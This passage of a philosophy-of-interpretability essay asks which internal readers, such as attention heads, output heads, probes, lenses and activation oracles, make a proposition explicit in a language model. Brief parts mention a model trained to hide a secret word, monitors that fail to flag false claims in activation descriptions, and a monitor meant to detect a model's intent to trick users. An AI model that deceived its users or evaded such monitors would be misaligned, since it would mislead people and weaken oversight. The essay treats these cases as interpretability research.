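for all these contexts, so no activation of this kind can tell the two differences apart, and one direction serves for both pairs. Jiang and colleagues also proved, for part of the training problem, that gradient descent tends to align such differences even without matching odds. However, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out, the softmax formula applies only to the final layer. The argument gives no direct reason to expect the same format at layer 12.

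### How much authority the output head has

The output head is the only reader whose result leaves the network. If no prompt could make a proposition affect that result, the proposition would make no difference to anything the model does. This is a reason to treat the head as the reader that matters, especially when explaining why a model gave a particular answer.

The output head reads only the last layer, and it scores tokens rather than propositions. It has a list of weights for "Yes" but none for the proposition that Greg lives in Italy, and "Yes" expresses a different proposition after every question. Something that a network has worked out can also shape the answer without reaching the output head. When GPT-2 small decides who John gave a drink to, one attention head apparently reads something close to the proposition that the first name mentioned is the repeated one, and then copies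 "Mary". The output head only has to give "Mary" a higher score, so if it were the only reader that counted, the proposition that led to the answer would not be explicit at all. It therefore seems better to rely on the output head for what the model is about to write, and on other components for how the model got there.

### Generated text as a channel

After the head produces probabilities, a program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, with the new token entering at the first layer. One choice among 128,000 tokens carries at most 17 bits, while the final activation takes about 65,000 bits to store, so most of what the last layer contains doesn't pass through the text. For example, if "Yes" had a probability of 60% and "No" 40%, the program passes on the word it picked without those probabilities.

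Information carries over to later positions through the generated text and through attention heads, which can read activations at earlier positions. But a head in layer 5 can read only what those positions contained as they entered layer 5. A result computed in layer 30 at one position can reach layer 5 at a later one only through a generated token. Writing a conclusion down therefore makes it available to readers that could not otherwise have received it, including the user.

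In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, a set of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did. When asked for a one-word answer, the model answered "YES" every time and so scored 50%. When it could first write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, it scored 90%. Villuri and colleagues consider this consistent with the written tokens adding computation, but leave the mechanism open.

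### The output head applied to earlier layers

When Geva and colleagues applied the output head to activations from intermediate layers, they were using a method called the logit lens. It often produces sensible guesses at the next token, even though the head never receives that activation by itself. The reason is that the layers add to a running sum. If $F_k$ is what layer $k$ adds and we ignore some rescaling, the final score for token $y$ is

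$$g(y)\cdot h_l + \sum_{k>l} g(y)\cdot F_k .$$

The lens shows the first term, the direct contribution of the activation at layer $l$ to the score. A high value means that the activation already favours the token in the format the head reads. The layers in between may not read this information, and their own contributions may outweigh it. If "Paris" leads "Rome" by two points at layer 20 and the remaining layers add three more points to "Rome" than to "Paris", the lens shows "Paris" even though the model outputs "Rome".

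*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several other models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it favoured some tokens so consistently that its average predictions differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, whereas the average predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models tested differed from each other by 0.0068 bits. The lens can fail in this way because networks use different formats at different depths, so a state it can't decode may still contain the answer.

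Their tuned lens corrects for this by translating the activation before the head reads it:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l).$$

Belrose and colleagues trained the matrix $A_l$ and the vector $b_l$ separately for each layer, to match the model's final predictions rather than the correct answers. Training therefore doesn't reward the lens for learning facts that the model doesn't express. But $A_l$ is still an extra reader outside the model, and for a model of Llama's width it would have nearly 17 million weights. A proposition that the tuned lens can read is therefore explicit for the lens. It becomes explicit for the model's own output head only if the remaining layers do a similar translation.

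To test whether the lens and the model rely on the same things, Belrose and colleagues found the directions that most affected the lens and removed each one from the model's own activations. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that mattered to the lens also mattered to the model. Most probes are supported by weaker evidence. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, group the logit lens with Pimentel and colleagues' probe, which is modeled on an attention head, because both imitate the model's own processing. They also report the criticism that the logit lens gives a largely incomplete causal explanation.

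The tuned lens sometimes decodes a better answer from an intermediate layer than the model gives as its output. Belrose and colleagues gave three models prompts whose worked examples had wrong answers. The lens's accuracy peaked at around 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer.

### Answers that models encode but do not give

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how often this happens with facts. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, had another language model judge which were correct, and added the correct answer by hand if it had not come up.

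Gekhman and colleagues define a model's knowledge of a fact relative to a method of scoring answers. It is the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the method scores the correct answer higher. "External" methods use only the model's output probabilities, either the probability of generating the answer or that of saying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The "internal" method is a linear probe, trained on other questions, that reads the activation produced by the question and a candidate answer together. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal method ranks answers better than every external one.

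One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gave eight pairs to rank. Gemma's probability of generating each answer ranked three pairs correctly, its probability of saying "True" ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight.

The probe scored higher than the best external method for every model and every type of question, by an average of 40% in relative terms. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, although the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts. Using the probe to pick from the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the missing correct answers were added to the choices, accuracy was 32.0%.

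Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only fairly small models with one wording of each question, and that a single mistake by the judge can change whether a model counts as knowing an answer perfectly. It matters more for explicitness that the probe and the model work from different states. The probe reads an activation computed after the model has been given the candidate answer, while the model has to generate its answer from the question alone. Similarly, a person who can't remember a name may still recognise it on a list, and it would be misleading to say that the name was explicit in their mind all along.

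For the probe, the proposition that this candidate is correct is explicit in the state that the question and candidate produce together. Gemma's five pairs out of eight suggest that the same proposition is also partly explicit for the output head when somebody asks the model to judge the candidate. The experiment does not show that "Volvo Buses" was explicit for any reader in the activation from which Gemma had to begin its answer.

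Villuri and colleagues compared readers in a more controlled setting. When Qwen3-0.6B answered "YES" to all 1,200 conclusions, a linear probe at layer 18 could still separate valid conclusions from invalid ones. The probe scored a randomly chosen valid conclusion above a randomly chosen invalid one 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference between the model's own scores for "YES" and "NO" was higher for the valid conclusion 89% of the time. The model always answered "YES" because this difference was positive even for invalid conclusions. Raising the threshold for answering "YES" from zero to a value fitted on other logical structures increased the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. In models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the score difference shrank to about one percentage point.

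So the verdict was largely explicit for the output head, because its dot products separated valid from invalid conclusions. The verdict was lost only when the program picked the higher-scoring token, so recovering it requires seeing the probabilities as well as the text. The dependence on tokens also appeared when Villuri and colleagues asked for "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't. With one order of the options, the 4-billion-parameter model's scores ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones only 3% of the time, so the head evidently received the verdict but attached it to the wrong letters.

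Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what researchers have called hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. A misplaced threshold cannot explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, though, because adding the same amount to every candidate's score doesn't change the ranking. Villuri and colleagues also found that when models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness at least as well as a probe did. The gap may therefore come partly from a probe detecting what a good answer looks like, although short names differ less in these features than whole sentences do.

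The threshold matters more in *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026), which asked eight models about imaginary worlds in which, for example, smoking prevents lung cancer. A probe trained on questions that agree with common sense recovered the answer the prompt supported at least 96.9% of the time. The models' own answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time, and the logit lens at the probe's layer did little better than chance. Ding and Zhang argue that the models weren't giving the same answer to everything. But "Yes" was correct for 47.5% of the questions, and one model scored exactly 47.5%, as it would have by always saying "Yes". Accuracy alone can't show whether the head failed to read the answer or read it but had its threshold in the wrong place.

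In such results, the activation may carry the wrong answer as well as the correct one. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one set of probes to find the correct answer and another to find the answer the model was about to give. The second set did better, often exceeding 90%. The same state therefore carries both answers, and the model's own layers and output head lead it to one of them.

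### When an outside reader becomes a consumer

A probe fitted for an experiment has the function of sorting statements correctly, because a researcher designed it for that, and it fails when the state it reads doesn't match the facts. But no part of the model produced that state for the probe to use, and Millikan's theory requires a producer adapted to the consumer. Stegmann's version drops that requirement, so a probe could already be a consumer if something depended on its outputs, for instance if a company used it to block false answers.

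The situation is different when developers train the reader and the network together. They often turn a language model into a classifier by attaching a new head and adjusting the weights of both to reduce the head's errors. The layers below then change in response to how well the head performs on their output, so the layers, as producer, and the head, as consumer, adapt to each other, much as dancing bees and their followers did. This is true wherever the head sits in the diagram and whether or not the original model had it.

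Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested a version of this. Linear heads read one layer of a small model, Pythia-160M, and had to predict which of 64 chosen words were in the text. Training minimised the sum

$$L_{\text{language}} + w\,L_{\text{heads}},$$

where $w$ sets how much the heads' errors count. Freshly fitted probes could then detect the words far better than in a model trained without the heads. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, they scored 0.97 to 0.99 instead of 0.77 to 0.80, at almost no cost to the model's predictions of text. Because the probes were new, the information had become easy to read in general, and not only for the heads that had shaped it. Attaching a head doesn't guarantee this. With 512 words, most of them rare, a head could keep its errors low by predicting "absent" every time, and fresh probes found nothing. Weighting the rare cases more heavily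 fixed the problem.

By contrast, Dingeto found that probes kept fixed while the model continued to train fell to near chance within 1,500 training steps, although the information was still there. A linear adjustment to the activations, fitted without labels, restored their performance. The content was no longer explicit for the old probes because nothing in training had kept its format stable for them.

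### Models that put activations into words

Since 2024, researchers have also trained language models to read another model's activations and describe them in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of several models to answer questions about activations, such as "Is this statement true?". They inserted the activations into the copy's residual stream after its second layer. In one test, the target model had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The fine-tuned copy named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. It often guesses wrongly, and because it wasn't trained to express doubt, it will answer even when it has little evidence.

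An oracle is a much more powerful reader than a linear probe, so much of an answer may come from the oracle itself. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this on an earlier method of the same kind in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* A version of Llama trained to read activations answered questions about countries, athletes and products with an average accuracy of 64%, the same as an ordinary Llama given only the original text. The trained reader could have reconstructed the text from the activations and answered from its own knowledge. When Li and colleagues gave the reader different knowledge from the model it was reading, the reader's answers often reflected its own knowledge.

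Karvonen and colleagues tried to rule this out by teaching target models invented facts about fictional people, which the oracle had never seen. When given a prompt containing only a person's name, oracles for three open models named details such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for a copy without the training. Some of the information must have come from the activations, though not much. The score also depends on the oracle's skill, so *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in an activation from whether an oracle can put it into words.

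Anthropic's natural language autoencoders describe activations in words without needing questions or labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation and a second to rebuild the activation from the description alone, rewarding both for accurate rebuilding. On a half-finished couplet, the descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". When the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt the activation and steered Claude in the resulting direction, the rhyme changed about half the time. The descriptions also contain false details, such as a particular king whom the text never mentions.

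On Millikan's theory, these errors aren't surprising. The consumer of the description is the second model, which succeeds when the words let it rebuild the activation, whether or not they are true in English. Using artificial texts whose contents were known exactly, Dingeto found that the pairs of models developed private codes, as the theory predicts, in which the second model relied on false wording. Replacing the second model with an independently trained one removed most of this reliance. For the original second model, a coded phrase could be a correct signal with a content that no English speaker would get from it.

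Other studies point to the same weakness in what these pairs learn. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a scoring model ranked the true account of a conversation's activation above accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But it ranked the true account above fluent accounts of the same activation with one to four false claims only 56% to 64% of the time. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that standard training makes the descriptions better at predicting a model's behaviour but adds more unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that long training can make the descriptions worse for some kinds of audit.

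### Defining representation by what can be recovered

If so many readers can recover so much, one might let recovery define representation. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, propose this for brains and artificial networks alike. Let $\pi$ be a readout, meaning any procedure that takes a state $h$ and returns a signal $s$, such as the category of an object. Then

$$h \text{ represents } s \iff \pi(h) = s.$$

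Under this definition, the cause of a state doesn't affect what the state represents. If somebody sees a rope and reports a snake, the activity in their visual cortex represents a snake, and misrepresents the rope, because the report is the readout. The definition also covers dreams, in which no outside object causes the activity. Onoo and colleagues exclude readouts that always return the same thing by requiring a readout to give the right signal for at least two inputs whose true signals differ.

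Many states can therefore represent the same input. Onoo and colleagues added noise to the activations of image networks, then searched for the image whose activations best matched the noisy ones. In the lower and middle layers of one network, they recovered nearly the original picture even when the noisy activations had a correlation of only 0.3 with the true ones.

The proposal agrees with the consumer-relative view that what a state represents depends on a reader, and it accounts for error without any theory of function. But it leaves the choice of reader free, which makes it hard to tell whether some errors belong to the state or the reader. Poulis and colleagues trained truth probes on affirmative statements, and the probes classified "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. Llama's activation therefore misrepresents the statement as false when one of these probes is the readout,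 but represents it as true when a better probe reads the same activation. It would be natural to blame the first probe and not the activation, but the definition gives no grounds for that unless something makes one readout the right one. For Millikan, the consumer's function determines which readout is right. Requiring two correct answers is far too weak a condition to replace it.

The definition also doesn't limit how much computation the readout can use. The search for a matching image runs the whole lower part of the network repeatedly, adjusting the image each time. This shows that the information survives in the activation, but not that any later layer could extract it. If the readout were limited to what a particular component can compute, the definition would describe what is explicit for that component, and a recoverable image would no longer automatically count as something the network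 represents.

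## What follows when readers differ

An attention head, the output head and an outside probe may extract different information from the same network. We then have to decide which of these readers count before we can say whether the network as a whole holds a proposition explicitly.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to continue short passages set in lines of limited width. The model broke its own lines at about the right column, so something in it must have tracked the line length. But the researchers found no sign of that length in the format the model uses to make reports.

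They looked for that format with the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. Before applying the output head to an earlier activation, it multiplies the activation by a matrix that estimates what the remaining layers usually do to it. Leaving out some rescaling, the score for token $y$ is

$$g(y)\cdot J_l h_l, \qquad J_l = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_l}\right],$$

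where $g(y)$ is the output head's list of weights for $y$. The average runs over a thousand prompts and covers effects on later positions too. A high score means that the activation would, in a typical context, make the model likelier to say $y$ now or later. The J-space is the part of an activation that a few of these token directions, usually no more than 25, can account for. It never explains more than 10% of the variation.

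When Gurnee and colleagues asked a model for the length of a line, number words appeared in the J-space and the model answered "46". They then replaced every number in the forties in the J-space with the matching one in the sixties, and the answer became "65". When the model was only continuing the text, the same replacement did not move the line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues did not identify which components break the lines, and those components might use the space left on the line instead of its length. But suppose that an attention head can extract the proposition that the line is 46 characters long, and that the output head cannot.

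### Four responses

One response is to say only that the proposition is explicit for that head. Another counts it as explicit for the network if any consumer reads it. A stricter rule requires it to be available to many different inferences. The last response privileges readers that control what the model reports or does. They give different verdicts on the line's length:

| Rule | While continuing the text | When asked about the length |
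|---|---|---|
| Name the reader | Explicit for the parts that break lines | Explicit for the parts that report as well |
| Any consumer | Explicit | Explicit |
| Many inferences | Not explicit | Explicit |
| Control of reports | Not explicit | Explicit |
| Control of action | Explicit | Explicit |

Specifying which parts of a network a proposition is explicit for omits nothing that the experiments found. People who worry about lying often need this relative claim, even though their question is about the model and not its heads. Suppose the model tells a user that a line has 60 characters, when the correct count, 46, was explicit only for the parts that break lines. The answer is then a mistake rather than a lie, because the correct count was not explicit for the parts that produced it.

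The any-consumer rule suits much of neuroscience. Baker and colleagues point out that neurons in the prefrontal cortex may hold something in working memory that turns out not to matter for any action. Another part of the brain still uses that state, even if the animal's behaviour doesn't show it. But the rule is very easy to satisfy. Yetman repeats William Ramsey's complaint that researchers call almost anything that lies causally between a network's input and its output a representation. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so if a test for reading a proposition gives a false positive 5% of the time, about 51 heads would pass by chance even if none of them read the proposition. Some states also carry both the right answer to a question and a wrong one, and under this rule a network with one consumer for each would explicitly hold both.

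The requirement that a stored proposition support many inferences comes from the philosophy of belief. In 1978 Stephen Stich, who later co-wrote the eliminativist argument, distinguished beliefs from "subdoxastic" states. Speakers of a language presumably store its grammatical rules in some form. Suppose $r$ is one of the rules stored in someone's language system, and she also believes that if $r$ is a rule, then Chomsky is wrong. She won't conclude that Chomsky is wrong, because the stored rule isn't available to her reasoning. If she believed that $r$ was a rule, she probably would. Gareth Evans made a related point in 1981. A rat that avoids a poisoned food has only a disposition to avoid it, whereas a person who believes the food is poisonous can avoid it, warn a friend or feed it to an enemy.

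Gurnee and colleagues effectively ran Stich's test. They asked the model for the first letter of the line's length, which requires combining the length with a fact about spelling. The model answered "F", and after the same replacement it answered "S", so the number was available for inference once the task required it. They also tested whether many operations read the same state. Swapping "France" for "China" in the J-space changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the matching answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength.

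Availability therefore comes in degrees, which makes any cut-off hard to defend. It is also unclear what to count. Several heads may serve a single inference, or one head may serve several, so the number of components that read a state doesn't show how many inferences it supports. The number of inferences also depends on which questions a researcher asks. Adding questions about a country's currency, flag and anthem could make the same state look more widely available.

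Privileging the readers that control reports or action avoids the counting, but reports and action can give different answers. Breaking a line is an action, so the length is explicit if control of action matters and not explicit if only reports do. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space while it read the question. Asked which language the passage was in, the model said French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. Yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still detected when a sentence in the passage was in French. The model therefore treated the passage as French if reports decide the matter, but as Spanish if the text it went on to write does.

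It seems best to describe the network by naming readers, and to use the other rules to choose which readers matter for a given question. To explain a false statement, one should look at the components that produced it. Finding out whether the model believes something takes more than that, and Stich's and Evans's demand is the most relevant rule here, even though it has no sharp threshold.

### Concepts without the proposition

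The lens found the number "46", not the proposition that the line is 46 characters long. It returns a list of single words, which can leave unclear how the words combine into a proposition. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues wrote the opening of the model's answer to commit the model to an option it had earlier rejected. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly in the J-space, though in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option. "BUT" suggests an objection but doesn't indicate what the objection is to.

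Chalmers warned about this gap between concepts and propositions, and Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, measured it. A monitor that sees only which concepts are active can't tell, for example, whether a model means to trick its user or the other way round. The researchers wrote 2,400 sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, and varied who acted on whom separately from who came first. They then trained linear probes to find out whether a given person was the one acting, where guessing would be right half the time:

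| Probe reads | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Stream without its J-space part | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random subspace of equal rank | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| J-space part | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

A reader limited to the J-space would thus get the concepts of doctor, nurse and treating, but little information about who treated whom. This disagreement differs in kind from the one over the line's length, because both readers get the concepts but only one gets the proposition they form.

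Two of their other results complicate this. Probes trained on some pairs of people and tested on another did worse than chance at the end of the sentence, even when they read the whole stream. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this to the probing set-up, but the near-perfect scores may still depend on patterns specific to each pair. When they removed the ten most active J-space directions at the person's own token, Gemma-3-27B-IT's accuracy on who did what fell from 99% to 74%. Removing random directions caused no similar drop. That model evidently needed something in its J-space to assign the roles, though a probe could barely read the roles there. The other two models showed no damage specific to roles.

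The work by Feng and colleagues that Chalmers discusses shows what kind of reader could put a proposition together. They found that when a text links a name to a country, the two activations share values in a "binding subspace". In a simplified version, each activation is the sum of a concept and a tag. If the text says that Greg lives in Italy and Anna lives in France, then

$$h_{\text{Greg}} = n_{\text{Greg}} + t_1, \quad h_{\text{Italy}} = c_{\text{Italy}} + t_1, \quad h_{\text{Anna}} = n_{\text{Anna}} + t_2, \quad h_{\text{France}} = c_{\text{France}} + t_2.$$

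Let $B$ be a matrix that keeps the tags and removes the concepts, and let the tags have length one and be at right angles. Then

$$(B h_{\text{Greg}})\cdot(B h_{\text{Italy}}) = t_1\cdot t_1 = 1, \qquad (B h_{\text{Greg}})\cdot(B h_{\text{France}}) = t_1\cdot t_2 = 0.$$

A reader can recover LivesIn(Greg, Italy) by comparing the two positions, but not from either one alone. An attention head makes this kind of comparison when it multiplies queries by keys, so the proposition could be explicit for a head but not for any MLP block at that stage. Neither tag contains "LivesIn" itself. The researchers supplied that relation by choosing texts in which people live in countries, and the same tags might well link Greg to Italy if he had only been born there. A component that handled only places of residence could use such a state correctly even if the relation weren't explicit.

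*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports that the subspace holding such links shifts position from one context to another, although the shifts follow a consistent pattern. These shifts make the task harder for a component with fixed weights. Researchers can correct for them, but finding out whether a model's later layers also do so, or avoid the problem by comparing only activations from the same context, requires studying those layers.

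Chalmers points out that a system may represent "I win this game of chess" as a goal or as a fact. It may not be possible to tell which from the state alone. For Millikan, this also depends on the consumer, because the state represents the proposition as a fact if the consumer adapts to it and as a goal if the consumer's function is to make it true.

### True or commonly asserted

A reader might also extract a whole proposition, but a different one from the one researchers think it extracts. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for deciding whether a state in a language model is belief-like, and holds that a state can meet each one to a degree. The standards help show how hard it is to separate "true" from "commonly asserted".

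To count as accurate, what a probe decodes must be mostly true on subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs. Researchers have to test this on settled facts, where many other properties coincide with truth. A true statement may also be easy to check online or accepted by most Westerners. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that probe accuracy fell from more than 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negated statements. Negations are easy to add, but the other properties are much harder to separate from truth.

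Coherence requires the decoded beliefs to be roughly consistent, to survive rephrasing and to extend to combinations such as "A and B". It can be tested without knowing the answers. For example, nobody needs to know how many stars are in the Milky Way to know that the number is either even or odd. But Herrmann and Levinstein note that "true in some other possible world" is also coherent, and they think "believed by most Westerners" would pass too. Majority belief might fail on contested subjects, because 60% of people could accept A and 60% accept B while only 20% accept both. On settled facts it would still pass, because if 99% accept each of two claims, at least 98% accept both.

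Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement, meant to make the representation useful "for us", and they expect what counts as uniform to change as methods improve. For a component inside the network, uniformity doesn't depend on what researchers find convenient. Suppose that truth about cities lies along a direction $u_1$ and truth about plants along $u_2$, with $u_1\cdot u_2=0$. The output of a hidden unit that computes $u_1\cdot h$ separates true from false statements about cities, but it doesn't depend on the component of $h$ along $u_2$. A researcher can fit a second probe for plants, but the unit's weights are fixed.

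Herrmann and Levinstein's use requirement is that the model draw on the state in a way appropriate to belief. In one of their examples, a person who wants to save money is choosing between a \$50 and a \$75 record player. If researchers push the state for "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsehood, a model that uses the state should recommend the \$75 one "because it is cheaper". This test is more informative than checking whether the model's answers get worse, because the expected recommendation follows from the content of the belief. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that such tests are difficult in general, since a model trying to deceive also does better with true beliefs.

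A widely repeated falsehood would best show whether a component tracks truth or what people commonly say. If the component responds to the claim that people use only 10% of their brains as it does to true statements, it tracks what people say. It still extracts a proposition, that the statement is commonly asserted, but this proposition is about what people say rather than about brains. A model could use it to predict text very well without representing whether the statement is true. Since pre-training rewards predicting text, there is no reason to assume that the component tracks truth until someone has tested both readings.

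### Is it only interpretation?

If what counts as explicit changes with the reader, one might suspect that explicitness is in the eye of the beholder. This doesn't follow. Salt dissolves in water and not in cooking oil, so its solubility is relative to a liquid, but no chemist's opinion affects whether it dissolves. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), a framework for auditing benchmarks, draws the corresponding distinction. Whether a representation $\phi$ encodes a variable $M$ depends only on the two of them. Whether $M$ is decodable depends also on a class of readouts $\mathcal R$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$, since it requires some $R$ in the class with

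$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(R(\phi), M)\big] < \epsilon,$$

where $\ell$ measures the error. Once somebody has specified $\mathcal R$ and $\epsilon$, the inequality holds or it doesn't.

A more serious objection is that someone has to specify the readers. Solubility is relative to a liquid, but chemists find liquids in the world, whereas theorists made up the class of "all linear functions". Baker and colleagues concede that an account based on usable information can't settle which decoders or tasks should matter. Two researchers could agree about every number in a network and still disagree about what is explicit in it, with each being correct by their own standard.

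Researchers can partly answer the charge by reporting how much a reader extracts, which doesn't require a threshold. About 360 grams of table salt dissolve in a litre of water and only about a hundredth of a gram of chalk, wherever anyone draws the line for "soluble". Theorists don't have to invent the readers either. An attention head's weights are as much a fact about the world as water is, and we can ask what that head extracts. Behaviour can also help identify which readers are relevant. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites evidence that decoders can find an object's category across much of the human visual system, but that only some of these areas predict how people categorise it.

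But even with a fixed reader, somebody must choose the cases. Take a reader that detects only whether the terms in a statement are closely associated. On affirmative statements association goes with truth, and on negated ones it goes with falsehood. If a share $q$ of the statements are negated, and half of each kind are true, the reader gets

$$1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits of usable information about truth. That is 1 bit with no negations, 0.53 bits if one statement in ten is negated, and nothing if half are. A researcher who picks the test sentences can therefore make truth look fully explicit or entirely absent for the same reader. The text the network was trained on would be a less arbitrary choice, particularly if training gave the reader its function, but people may use the model on very different text.

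Whether a proposition is explicit for a named component, on stated inputs, is an objective matter, just as it is an objective matter whether a substance dissolves in a given solvent. But if no component is named, the claim that a *network* holds a proposition explicitly does depend on the theorist's interests, unless something about the network itself determines which readers count. That is awkward for anyone who wants to move from explicitness to belief, since we normally suppose that what people believe doesn't depend on what a theorist is interested in.

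### Discrete for a reader

Ramsey and colleagues required beliefs to be discrete, interpretable and causally active, and found no such states in their toy network. An activation that a particular reader uses can come close to meeting these requirements. Suppose a later head reads one proposition along direction $a$ and another component reads a different proposition along direction $b$. Adding $\epsilon d$ to the activation changes what they read by $\epsilon\,(a\cdot d)$ and $\epsilon\,(b\cdot d)$. If $d$ is orthogonal to $b$ but not to $a$, the network can gain or lose the first proposition without any change to the second. A stream with 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 mutually orthogonal directions but many more that are nearly orthogonal, so in practice the separation will be approximate.

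Gurnee and colleagues also found evidence that a state with the right content can be causally active. When they gave Sonnet 4.5 the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appeared in the J-space although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 such prompts, swaps produced the matching answer 70% of the time. Ramsey and colleagues saw no sense in asking whether one representation rather than another had caused their network's answer. That question makes sense here and has an answer, at least for a concept. If the prompt asked about something else, the state for "spider" could also be idle, as Alice's second reason for going to the office was.

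A state like this lasts only while the network processes the text. Ramsey and colleagues had already objected that people keep their beliefs for years, so a defender of belief has to address the weights.

### What reads the weights

If we count each component of a running network as a function with its weights built in, no component takes the weights as input. We could also count matrix multiplication as a component that takes the weights as one of its two inputs, since the chip fetches them from memory. But multiplication treats every weight the same way, and in its one step it extracts only products of numbers, not propositions. Gradient descent also takes the weights as input during training, but it is no better able to extract a proposition from them.

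On the consumer-relative view, a fact in the weights is tacit rather than explicit for every part of the network. It becomes explicit when a component uses those weights to write something into the residual stream that a later component can read.

That doesn't make the fact inseparable from all the others. Suppose a layer stores two verdicts, $v_1$ on "Dogs have fur" and $v_2$ on "Fish have scales", each of them 1 for true and −1 for false. The statements arrive as the activations

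$$k_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, 1), \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, -1),$$

and the layer has just two weights,

$$w = v_1 k_1 + v_2 k_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(v_1+v_2,\; v_1-v_2).$$

Since $k_1$ and $k_2$ have length one and are at right angles, $w\cdot k_1 = v_1$ and $w\cdot k_2 = v_2$, so the layer gives both verdicts correctly. If both verdicts are "true", the weights are $(\sqrt2, 0)$. If only the verdict on dogs changes, they become $(0, -\sqrt2)$. Both weights have changed, and each helps to store both facts, but the verdict on fish is the same.

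This answers two of Ramsey and colleagues' arguments. They inferred that, because every weight served many propositions, no proposition was a discrete part of the network, but here one verdict can be added or removed without changing the others, even though no weight belongs to it alone. They also couldn't see how one stored disposition could be active while another was idle. In this network, when the activation is $k_1$, the term $v_1(k_1\cdot k_1)$ produces the whole output and $v_2(k_2\cdot k_1)$ is zero. If the activations overlapped, say with $k_1\cdot k_2=0.3$, the edit to dogs would also shift the output for fish by 0.3 times the change. How discrete the stored facts are therefore depends on how much the network's activations overlap, which researchers can measure.

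The eliminativist has a good reply, which is that the layer stores a link from an input to an output, and that may be less than a belief. Chalmers reports that an edit that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome worked in only one direction. Given "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". He adds that such edits seem to apply to particular words, so "cheese" and "fromage" need separate edits. A person who believes that the tower is in Rome can name the city given the tower, or the tower given the city, in any language she speaks. If a network needs a separate link for each wording and direction, then each link can be added or removed on its own, but there may be no single item that is the belief.

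When a person says that a passage is Spanish and continues it in Spanish, folk psychology explains both actions by one belief, that the passage is Spanish. In Sonnet 4.5, the swap to "French" changed the model's report but not its continuation, so the two had different causes inside the model. An eliminativist can therefore accept everything the consumer-relative view says about heads and layers, and add that it describes many small active states, each explicit for a few readers, whereas folk psychology posits one state that the whole person acts on. By Stich's own 1978 distinction, states that are discrete for only one reader would be subdoxastic rather than beliefs.

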